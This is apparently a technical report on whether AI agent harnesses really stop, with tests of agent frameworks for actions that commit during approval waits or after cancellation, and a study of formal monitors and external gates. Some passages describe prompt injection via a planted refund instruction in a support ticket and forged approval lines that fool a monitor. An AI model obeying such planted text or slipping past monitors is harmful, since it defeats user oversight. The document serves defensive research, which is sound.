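Here Straces(s) contains the specification's traces, with silences included, and out(… after σ) is the set of everything the system may output next, including δ. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Once an agent has stopped, the specification allows only silence, so the set on the right is {δ}, and an agent that sends a late email fails the test.

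An implementation can also fail by staying silent where the specification requires an output, as an example in *Talking quiescence* (2012) shows. If a harness must confirm a stop, the specification does not allow δ, the absence of output, until the harness has done so. Testing for δ therefore catches a missing confirmation, which a monitor driven only by events would overlook.

Testers cannot see from outside that a system is unable to produce output, so they wait for a fixed time *M* and then record δ, the symbol for silence. In *Time for Quiescence*, Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025) formalized this practice by adding a clock that restarts at every visible action. Outputs must arrive before the clock reaches *M*, and the tester records silence at exactly *M*. They proved that tests with the clock give the same verdicts as tests in the untimed theory.

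The proof assumes that every output arrives before *M*, but an agent can easily violate this. Suppose a user stops an agent four seconds into a 30-second command, but the command keeps running and changes a file at the end. A tester who waits ten seconds after the stop will record silence and pass the harness, 16 seconds before the file changes.

A single waiting time also works poorly when some outputs are much slower than others. Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold (2026), in *Quiescence in Concert*, point out that a short limit passes faulty systems, while a long one delays every verdict. They give each output channel its own clock and limit. An output restarts only its own channel's clock, while an input restarts all of them.

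A test can treat an agent's model requests and its effects as separate channels, each with its own timer. Pressing Stop counts as an input, so it restarts both timers. The time limit for requests has to exceed the longest retry wait, and the limit for effects has to exceed the longest command in the test. A tester who wrote the script knows both numbers. With a real agent, nobody may know how long leftover work can run, so a minute without activity is weak evidence that the agent has stopped.

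Checking for live processes helps because it doesn't rely on waiting. *Compositional Liveness-Preserving Conformance Testing of Timed I/O Automata* (2019) distinguishes "enforced" quiescence, in which the system can do nothing until it receives input, from "safe" quiescence, in which it may wait for input or produce output on its own. A stopped agent should be in enforced quiescence. Both look the same while the system is silent, but a live process suggests that more output may follow. An empty process list is less conclusive, since the agent may have started a job on another machine.

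### How many clean runs are enough

Even with a scripted model, the same stop test can pass on one run and fail on the next, because the stop may arrive just before or just after the harness checks for it. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause.

Suppose a violation occurs with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

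(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent commits no violations in 300 runs, its true violation rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. Khan gives 1.3% for the same count, using the two-sided Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious.

Small tests rule out much less. After twenty clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 14%. Joshi recommends thirty runs for the approval and hook phases, where races are likely, but after thirty clean runs the rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

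These bounds hold only for the conditions tested. If a tester spreads 300 runs evenly over the six phases, each phase gets 50, so a clean result can bound the rate in any one phase no lower than about 6%. Repeating a fully deterministic test adds nothing, since every run gives the same result.

Failures are informative after far fewer runs than successes. A single violation disproves a guarantee, and three violations in three runs imply a violation rate of at least 37%, with 95% confidence.

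### One harness, tested by its builder

Stopping an agent is an ordinary event. Logs from about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom show 40 turns that the user stopped and 320 that ran to completion, though Joshi warns that both counts are lower bounds. The card for stopping sets five requirements:

- After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model.
- The harness withdraws every open approval request.
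- Subagents stop, and say who stopped them.
- The model later hears only the truth about what happened.
- The process exits with the correct code, after running its closing hooks.

Joshi had passing tests for the first three. The last two turned out to be false when Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its change. Crewroom waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which normally means success. This happened in all three runs.

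The first requirement concerns new model requests, and none followed the interruption. But an effect still committed after the user had pressed stop and the harness had reported an abort. The rule that nothing new starts is therefore weaker than quiescence, and a test that counts only new requests and tool calls would have passed Crewroom. Oddly, killing the whole harness worked better. When Joshi did this during a 30-second command, the command stopped too in all three runs, though ending a running tool cleanly is a separate problem.

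Joshi also scored Crewroom on a checklist with one item per card. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and five went untested. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures rest on 12 distinct observations. Most scenarios ran only once, in a mode without the usual window, and with a scripted provider on a route other than Crewroom's main one. Joshi also wrote the checklist and the scoring rule. The totals are therefore weak evidence about other harnesses, but the interrupted command is a clear counterexample for Crewroom.

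### Six frameworks against the four clauses

Khan found stronger evidence that the problem is widespread by testing six open-source frameworks against the four clauses on approval, rejection, resuming, and cancellation or timeout. Each test was the smallest workflow that could show a given fault, with ordinary functions as tools and no model. Khan defined in advance what would count as a violation, and every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments.

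| Framework | Another action commits during an approval wait | Effect repeats on resuming | Late effect after cancellation | Late effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
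| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No; it refuses to set a timeout on some tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | The effect lands, and only then does the caller hear of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval fault, which Khan calls a sibling leak, arises because these frameworks can run several branches of a workflow in parallel, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. Suppose one branch asks the user to approve a refund while another emails the customer to announce it. The email goes out while the user is still deciding.

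Sending the email before the user decides also defeats the clause on rejection, because rejecting the refund doesn't recall the email. A faster user wouldn't help, because in every violating test the effect committed before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

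To check that this wasn't a quirk of hand-picked examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, with one approval request at a random position and one to three steps with effects. LangGraph runs steps in batches, and an approval request stops it from starting the next batch but doesn't stop the current one. The results match that design exactly:

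- Of the effects in the same batch as the approval request, 577 of 577 committed during the wait.
- Of the effects on parallel branches but in later batches, 0 of 331 did.
- Of the effects that came after the approval request on its own branch, 0 of 363 did.

A developer can therefore protect an action in LangGraph by placing it after the approval request on the same branch. This makes the most dangerous action wait for approval, but it doesn't satisfy the clause, which covers every effect that needs control. The random workflows covered only LangGraph, so the evidence for the other frameworks comes from the small hand-written tests.

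When resumed, both versions of LangGraph rerun the paused step from its beginning. If that step charged a card before asking for approval, it charges the card again after the user approves. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK keep the results of completed work and don't repeat it.

Whether a tool stops when cancelled depends on implementation details that a user never sees. In the Python frameworks where Khan tested both coroutines and worker threads, a tool written as a coroutine (a function that Python can interrupt at set points) stopped cleanly. The same tool on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program, finished its work after the caller had received confirmation of the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even the coroutine-style tool kept running, because it consists of promises, which JavaScript can't interrupt.

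The frameworks differ most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the effects occurred after it had expired. OpenAI's SDK is the most cautious and doesn't allow a timeout on a synchronous tool, which it can't cancel. These differences suggest that agent frameworks can be built to avoid late effects.

Whether these results are bugs is debatable. The frameworks' developers never formally promised Khan's four clauses, and Khan describes a mismatch between what the controls do and what operators expect. LangGraph's documentation does warn that a step reruns on resuming. But Khan found no documentation saying parallel effects continue during an approval wait, and LangGraph's developers describe the feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops. The tests also cover only particular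 versions of open-source software. Hosted agent platforms may do better or worse, but outsiders cannot instrument them the same way.

### A contrast with Temporal

An obvious remedy is to run agents on an engine built for reliable workflows. Khan tried Temporal, which records each completed step in a durable history so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan turned off Temporal's automatic retries so that they couldn't cause a repeated effect.

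Temporal fixed only the repeated effects. Khan shut down the worker program while the workflow was waiting for approval, delivered the decision, and had a new worker rebuild the workflow from its history. The effect committed before the wait happened only once, because Temporal returned the recorded result instead of running the step again.

The other faults remained. An action on a parallel branch committed its effect while the workflow's status showed that it was awaiting a decision. A step that ran past its deadline committed its effect after the caller had been notified of the timeout. Cancellation depended on heartbeats, the regular signals a running step sends to Temporal. A step that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing, but an otherwise identical step without heartbeats still committed its effect.

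Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts in these terms and never implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Temporal works as documented, but an operator who adopts it for crash recovery doesn't also get a working stop button.

### How often real models trigger the fault

A framework that permits a leak will leak only if the model requests the wrong combination of actions. Khan therefore connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had proved likely to trigger the fault. The workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. Each model did 300 runs.

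| Model | Runs in which the action committed during the approval wait |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

A leak occurred whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one, such as a lookup, and never otherwise. In Khan's workflow, the framework handled these combined requests the same way every time, so the differences between the rows come entirely from how often each model made them. With Khan's proposed fix, an external gate that every effect must pass, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

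Results were similar on other frameworks, with GPT-4o leaking in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. An attacker can also trigger the fault. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and LangGraph issued it during the approval wait each time.

A model may appear to pass a test because of the service used to reach it. Llama almost never combined the two kinds of action when Khan used OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models. Through another provider, the same model combined them in 8% of runs across ten tasks, and in 90% of runs on the worst task. A control had already raised doubts about the OpenRouter result. Even with the consequential tool removed, Llama never called the two harmless tools together through OpenRouter, so caution could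 not explain why it kept them separate.

The fault seems to be rare in ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. In 71 of those turns, the model requested at least one consequential action, but never alongside a harmless lookup. With no cases in 71 turns, the true rate could still be about 4%, or higher if requests within the same conversation resemble each other. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

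GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions at once in 9 of its 52 turns with such actions, while Claude never did. That combination is worse, because approving or rejecting one action does not hold back the other. When Khan wrote five tasks that called for two independent effects, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Of the 165 τ-bench tasks that Khan examined, 60 need at least two consequential changes. An agent that has behaved well on one kind of work may therefore start to leak when its owner gives it another kind or replaces the model, even if the framework stays the same.

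Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of stop controls failing. Six concerned repeated effects, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned several approval requests pending at once. None described an action that went ahead while a person was still deciding. That may be because this seldom happens, or because people who reject an action don't think to check whether another has already gone through.

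## Building a monitor from the rule

A monitor can check the quiescence rule without storing the task's history, even though the rule covers all of it. For the basic rule, G(a → (¬e S u)), the monitor needs one bit of memory and a few lines of code, though supplying that code with the right events is much harder than writing it.

### One bit of memory

Let W(i) be the value of ¬e S u at event i, so that W(i) is true while the task is open and false while it is closed. By the definition of "since", W(i) is true if a start occurred at some point j, no later than i, and no end has occurred after j. If j = i, then event i is itself a start. If j is earlier, then event i isn't an end, and the same start had already made W(i−1) true. Together, these two cases give a recursion:

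W(i) = u(i) ∨ (W(i−1) ∧ ¬e(i)), with W(0) = false

The monitor reports a violation at event i if a(i) ∧ ¬W(i) holds, meaning an effect commits while the task is closed. Because W starts as false, an effect that commits before any request is also a violation.

The recursion uses only the current event and the previous value of W. After each event, the monitor can therefore overwrite the old bit and forget the event. Here it runs on a trace in which a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder:

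| Point | Event | W after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u*: the user makes the request | true | fine |
| 2 | A command starts uploading a new backup | true | fine |
| 3 | *a*: the agent moves 40 files | true | fine |
| 4 | *e*: the agent asks which duplicates to delete | false | fine |
| 5 | *u*: the user answers | true | fine |
| 6 | *a*: the agent deletes the duplicates | true | fine |
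| 7 | *e*: the agent sends its final reply | false | fine |
| 8 | *e*: the user presses Stop to be sure | false | fine |
| 9 | The harness saves its log | false | fine |
| 10 | *a*: the upload finishes and replaces the old backup | false | violation |

At point 10, W is false ∨ (false ∧ true), which is false, and an effect has committed. The monitor needs to identify the upload as part of this task, but it doesn't need to record that the upload began at point 2.

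A monitor that must report at the end of the day whether the agent ever broke the rule needs a second bit, which it sets at the first violation and never clears. This bit doesn't show whether the next effect is allowed. If the user makes a new request at point 11, W becomes true again and the agent may act. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) makes the same distinction between an audit record, which should keep every past violation, and a check on the current request. If the check uses the permanent bit, one forbidden attempt will make it reject every valid request that follows.

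### Larger rules

Havelund and Roşu's method extends this recursion to every formula in past-time temporal logic. The monitor stores one bit for each part of the formula that refers to the past, and computes the values from the smallest parts up to the whole formula.

Take the version of the rule with a grace period of *d* seconds that a cancellation cuts short. Its monitor stores W, a second bit C for ¬c S u (no cancellation since the last start), and a time *t*. At each event, it does the following:

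1. If *e* holds and W is true, set *t* to the current time.
2. Set W to u ∨ (W ∧ ¬e).
3. Set C to u ∨ (C ∧ ¬c).
4. If *a* holds, report a violation unless W is true, or C is true and *t* lies at most *d* seconds back.

Step 1 must come before step 2 because the grace period begins only if the task was open just before the end signal, and that information is lost after step 2. If the steps were swapped, the monitor would never set *t*, and the agent would have no grace period.

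Formulas with future operators, such as "always" and "until", need another approach because a finite trace may not be enough to determine whether they hold. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed using three verdicts, and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adopts them for monitoring language models. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if no continuation could violate it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. To compute these verdicts, a program builds one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and finds the states in each from which no continuation would be accepted. It then combines the two automata into a single machine with a verdict attached to every state.

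For the quiescence rule, this machine has three states: closed, open and broken. The start of a task moves it from closed to open, the end of the task moves it back, and any effect in the closed state moves it permanently to broken. The verdict is "inconclusive" in the first two states and "violated" in the third. No state has the verdict "satisfied", because an agent that has obeyed the rule so far can still break it later. If we build a machine the same way for "the agent eventually falls quiet", its verdict is always "inconclusive".

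Large formulas can produce enormous automata. Progression avoids building an automaton. After each event, it rewrites the formula into the condition that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Alamdari and colleagues prefer this method because people can read the remaining formula, and developers can add or remove rules without rebuilding anything. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo write in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) that progression can be slow to detect a violation, because the rewritten formula may not simplify to "false" as soon as violation becomes unavoidable. The quiescence rule is simple enough to avoid that delay.

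Each of these monitors has a fixed set of bits, so none can handle an unlimited number of tasks. First-order monitors instead keep a record for each value that appears in the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses one called MonPoly, whose formulas can include variables and time limits, and checks some of its results with two others, DejaVu and the formally verified VeriMon.

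For the quiescence rule, the record is the set of open tasks. A start u(k) adds task *k*, an end e(k) removes it, and an effect a(k) is a violation if *k* isn't in the set. Closed tasks take up no memory because the monitor treats them like tasks that never started. Two of the additional rules, which prevent a cancelled task from restarting and an effect from committing twice, require the monitor to remember each cancelled task or committed effect for as long as a repeat could arrive.

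| Monitor | Time per event | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit monitor | Constant | One bit |
| Havelund and Roşu's method | Proportional to the formula's length | Proportional to the formula's length |
| Three-valued automaton | One table lookup | One state, plus a table that can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length |
| Progression | Depends on the formula, not on the trace's length | The remaining formula |
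| Set of open tasks | One lookup for the task and one for each task above it | One entry per open task |
| Set of open tasks with a grace period | The same, plus a comparison of times | One entry per open or recently closed task |

In practice, intercepting the events takes longer than checking the rule. Ferrando timed a tool call inside a monitoring framework at 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, even though these monitors returned immediately without doing any work. A language model usually takes far longer than any of these times to write a reply.

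### Five systems for language-model agents

Several systems already check agents' tool calls against formal rules. Most can enforce some version of the quiescence rule, but three of the five compared here work best if other code computes W for them.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger can be an action about to start or the agent finishing, and the response can be to stop the agent or ask the user. AgentSpec has no temporal operators. A developer could block every action while a "task closed" condition is true, but would have to write the code that keeps the condition up to date.

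*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which can require one call to come before another, such as identifying a customer before looking up an order. Unlike an identification, a start expires at the next end signal. Agent-C can also query the state of the agent's tools, so the simplest solution would be to store W in that state and require it to be true before each call.

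Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, expresses rules as contracts in temporal logic over finite traces. Each contract separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. Only the agent's actions occupy positions in the trace. A user's message has no position and only changes the context for the next action, and a click on Stop would have no position either. To work around this, a developer could have the harness grant a permission when a task starts and withdraw it when the task ends, then write a contract that requires the permission for every call.

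AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), can express the rule itself. It has no "since", so the formula has to look forward from each end instead of backward from each effect:

(¬a unless u) ∧ G(e → (¬a unless u))

The formula "φ unless ψ" means φ stays true until ψ occurs, or forever if ψ never does. AgentLTL calls this operator "weak until". The first half of the rule forbids effects before the first start, and the second half forbids them between an end and the next start.

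AgentLTL's traces contain only tool calls, so the harness must add entries for starts and ends before this formula can be checked. The built-in test for a tool call checks whether the call occurred anywhere in the trace, so *a*, *e* and *u* have to be custom tests that examine one position. The variant G(e → X(¬a unless u)), where X means "at the next point", would report a violation whenever a turn closed, because AgentLTL treats X as false at the end of a trace.

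Ferrando's AgenticRV converts activity from agent frameworks and protocols into a common event format and passes the events to whatever monitors the developer attaches. It has no rule language of its own; Ferrando attached Reelay, a monitor for past-time temporal logic. A developer could write the rule for a monitor like Reelay or attach the one-bit program directly. Either way, the developer would have to keep a separate state for each task.

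| System | When it acts | How to express the quiescence rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before an action | As a custom condition that contains W |
| Agent-C | While the model is writing a tool call | Most simply as a check on stored state |
| ContrAgent | Before a call, or on a finished trace | Most simply as a permission |
| AgentLTL | Before a call, or on a finished trace | Directly, with extra trace entries |
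| AgenticRV | Before operations it can hold back; it only observes others | Directly, through an attached monitor |

The timing of these checks limits what the systems can enforce. Agent-C makes the model replace a forbidden call before the model finishes writing it, but a process that is already running involves no new call. The other four check a call before the tool runs, so they would allow the backup upload at point 2 and could not stop it afterward. AgenticRV can also receive an event when a tool finishes, so a monitor could at least report the upload. If they check only new calls, all five systems enforce the weaker rule that no tool starts after the end.

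### What the systems achieved

None of the published tests of these systems measured late effects, but they suggest that code outside the model enforces rules more reliably than instructions in the prompt do. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unsupervised agent blocked 32% of the tasks that the procedures forbid. Putting the procedure in the prompt raised this to 94%, but success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 64%. ContrAgent blocked 98% of forbidden tasks and kept success at 90%. With a smaller version of the model, the agent with the procedure in its prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

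Kamath and colleagues measured how often agents followed the tool-use policies in τ-bench. Agents with open-weight models did so 38% of the time without guardrails, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 77.4% to 100% with Agent-C, and GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. Since Agent-C rejects any call that breaks its written specification, the perfect scores mostly confirm that it works as designed. AgentSpec's developers report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in their own tests and added milliseconds of delay.

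Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of workflow. Blocking each forbidden call with a warning improved compliance for five of them, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score rose from 0.596 to 0.867. But in this mode AgentLTL treats an identical call made immediately afterwards as a deliberate override and allows it, so an agent could still send an email after its task ended by making the same call twice in a row. A stricter mode terminates the run after repeated violations. It lowered compliance for three models because they could no longer recover from their mistakes, but recovery matters less once a task has ended.

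Ferrando's main test was small and scripted, with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. A temporal monitor and a monitor for report contents each missed two of the six when used alone. Together they blocked all six and none of the safe requests.

### Formal monitors against model judges

Another option is to give a language model the log and ask whether the agent broke the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with a hybrid called TRAC, in which a language model only labels the events and a progression monitor applies the rule. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments in text-based environments, under rules such as delivering one package before another. Across 40 runs, TRAC with a small labelling model detected violations more accurately than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't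 reliably help, so their main difficulty seems to be keeping track of events over time.

To isolate that difficulty, the researchers generated random events and asked models whether one event had occurred and another had followed it. The gap between the two ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy fell to nearly chance. Frontier models handled this simple rule well, but their accuracy dropped on a more complex one. Accuracy also fell as the number of simultaneous rules rose from 1 to 20.

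A good judge might apply the quiescence rule correctly for a single task, because the rule is about as simple as the one that frontier models handled well in the study, and today's models are stronger. Several interleaved tasks would be more like the test with many rules. A program that stores one bit per task will track each task's state correctly in either case.

Formal monitors can still perform poorly if the trace lacks the events their rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide text in tool outputs to try to hijack an agent, and in STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. Five general rules require approval before risky types of action, such as deleting data or sending money.

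| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

All three monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the errors didn't come from a faulty monitor. The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, because the user sends one message and never responds to a proposal. Every payment therefore looked unapproved, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. On the banking tasks, the rules fired in 79% of harmless runs.

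More specific rules did better. When the payment rule fired only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The gap was larger on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent, which used contracts based on R-Judge's own list of risks, flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Both systems apply temporal logic deterministically, so the difference must come mainly from the rules and the tests for individual events.

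These benchmarks can't measure how well a monitor would enforce quiescence, because their recordings stop when the agent gives its final answer and don't include any effects that occur later.

### Why prediction adds little

Some monitors try to intervene before a violation occurs. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from past runs, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. In one example, a household robot must not switch on a microwave with a fork inside. Before the robot picks anything up, the estimated chance that it will do so is 4%. The estimate is 34% once the fork is in the microwave, and the system can step in before the robot presses the button.

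Prediction helps when a violation is hard to stop at the last moment, as when a car approaches a junction too fast. A quiescence monitor doesn't need to predict violations, because when an effect is about to commit, W already determines whether it would break the rule. Earlier in the task, a prediction that the agent will probably overrun doesn't justify stopping work the user has asked for.

Acting on forecasts can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. When Pro2Guard stopped the household agent at a predicted risk of 10%, it intervened in 93.6% of unsafe tasks, but the agent completed only 17.5% of its tasks. When Pro2Guard instead asked the agent to reconsider, it intervened in 65.4% of unsafe tasks, and the agent completed 80.4% of its tasks. Each decision took 5–30 milliseconds.

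A forecast might still help with cleanup. If a command often outlasts its turn, the harness could warn the user or avoid starting it near the end of a turn. A list of running processes provides much of the same information without a learned model.

### Turning raw activity into events

The recursion's accuracy depends on the code that decides which log entries count as *u*, *e* and *a*. In the AgentDojo and STAC study, this code looked for keywords in tool names and classified 47 of 54 names exactly as a person had. An early version took "ack" as a sign of approval and so matched the names of unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. It also mistook some read-only tools for approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

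A developer might make a similar mistake by treating any message to the user as a sign that the agent has finished. Xiao and colleagues found that in 97–99% of the τ²-bench runs that Claude 3.7 completed successfully, the model wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn. A monitor that treated each such message as an end would raise constant false alarms, so the monitor should use the harness's record of when the turn closed.

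Starts need protection from forgery. The rule for payments accepted any recipient that appeared in what looked like an account record, so a single planted line made the attacker's account look familiar in 94% of the 403 banking runs that the monitor would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then accepted only records returned by a lookup that the agent had made, which cut the figure to zero without reducing detection. If the monitor took *u* from the conversation text, a planted line that resembles a user's approval could reopen a closed task in the same way.

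The trace has to record some information from the beginning. Ferrando proves that an exact monitor exists only if any two histories that look identical to it have the same correct verdict. Suppose the trace records when the agent requests an email but not when the mail server accepts it. No monitor can then distinguish an email that leaves before the turn ends from one that leaves a minute later. The trace needs task labels for the same reason. In one of Ferrando's tests, the agent obtained approval for incident A and then tried to send a report on incident B. The monitor blocked the report when it kept the incidents separate but allowed it when the labels were missing.

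The AgentDojo and STAC study proposes 12 fields that every event should carry, including a timestamp, a session and an approval identifier. To check quiescence, a monitor also needs fields for the task, its parent task, and whether the event marks a request, a commit or an end.

### Missing and misplaced events

If an end signal never reaches the monitor, W stays true and late effects go undetected. If a start signal is lost, legitimate effects look like violations. The monitor recovers at the next start or end of the same task, because those events set W correctly regardless of its previous value. If the task's final end signal is lost, no later event will reset W, so only a time limit on the start can correct the error.

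The monitor also needs to see events in the right order. If an email is sent just before the turn ends but its record arrives just after the end signal, the monitor will report a violation that never happened. The reverse error would hide a real violation. AgenticRV numbers events as they arrive. If it detects a gap in delivery, it marks the affected monitor as out of step so that nobody relies on an outdated state. A cautious quiescence monitor would then treat the task as closed until a new start signal arrives.

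Losing other kinds of event does no harm, since they don't change W. Lost events are more likely to cause errors in rules that count steps. For example, one of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six observations, so filtering out irrelevant entries can make an old approval look recent.

### Getting the formula wrong

A monitor can also work perfectly but enforce the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety, and identifies translating plain language into formal rules as the main bottleneck. Language models write syntactically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but a valid formula may not mean what was intended. In the starkest example, GPT-4o's translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were valid in 96.1% of cases but correct in only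 24.8%. The best specially trained model was correct in 34.2%.

That result probably overstates the danger for a one-line rule, since PDDL problems are much longer and GPT-4o is an old model. The evidence in this field is also thin. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but only one of the six systems they compared, AgentSpec, reported its delay in milliseconds. They gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, including the 100% conformance of systems such as Agent-C. When they repeated their own search in September, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies and revealed ten eligible ones they had missed.

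Even a short rule is easy to mistranslate. "After the task ends, the agent must do nothing" could become G(e → G ¬a), which forbids every later effect, even after a new request. It could also become G(e → X ¬a), which forbids an effect only at the next event. Both formulas are syntactically valid, and a quick reading might not reveal the problem.

Short traces expose both errors. The sequence start, end, start, effect should pass, but the first formula rejects it. The sequence start, end, log entry, effect should fail, but the second formula accepts it. With four kinds of event (start, end, effect and anything else), there are only 340 traces of up to four events, so a developer can test them all. Ferrando tested a larger rule this way, comparing Reelay with an independently written program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, and found no disagreement in 5,910 verdicts. This comparison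 catches programming errors, but both programs could be built on the same misunderstanding of the rule. Someone who knows what the rule is meant to require should therefore check the verdicts for at least a few traces by hand.

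## Blocking actions at a gate outside the agent

To prevent a late email, a system needs a gate, a component outside the agent that must approve each effect before it can commit. The gate can check effects with the one-bit monitor, because an effect is late exactly when W is false. The rules a gate can enforce depend on the events it can prevent, and researchers studied this relationship long before language-model agents existed.

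### Which rules a gate can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to past steps, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the basis that later steps might repair it. It must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved from these limits that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

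One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state where sending is allowed, and a file read moves it to a state where any attempt to send terminates the program. The quiescence rule has almost the same structure, with an end signal in place of the file read and an effect in place of the message. It adds only that a new start returns the monitor to its first state.

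Termination is a clumsy response to a late effect, because the user may want to give the agent another task. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors with more options:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
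- An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

Suppression is enough to enforce the quiescence rule, since the gate can drop the late email and leave the agent ready for its next request. With insertion, a gate that had the right credentials could send a cancel request to a remote system, but the remote system might not carry it out.

Ligatti and colleagues also set two standards for enforcement. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of executions that already obey it. A gate that refuses everything is sound but useless, so any test of a gate must include effects it should allow.

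In later work, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, which they called infinite renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor can hold actions back until the sequence is acceptable, then release them together.

"The agent eventually falls quiet" is not such a property. An agent that sends an email every hour forever is quiet between emails but never falls quiet for good. A gate can still guarantee quiet by enforcing the stronger rule that no effect commits after the task ends. Schneider points out that enforcing a stronger rule always enforces the weaker one too, though it may forbid executions that the weaker rule allows.

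### Events a gate can only observe

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot prevent a violation because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact test. They divide events into those the monitor can prevent and a set *O* of those it can only observe. A rule *P* then has to satisfy a stricter version of the safety definition:

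σ ∉ P → ∃i (σᵢ does not end in an event from O, and ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P)

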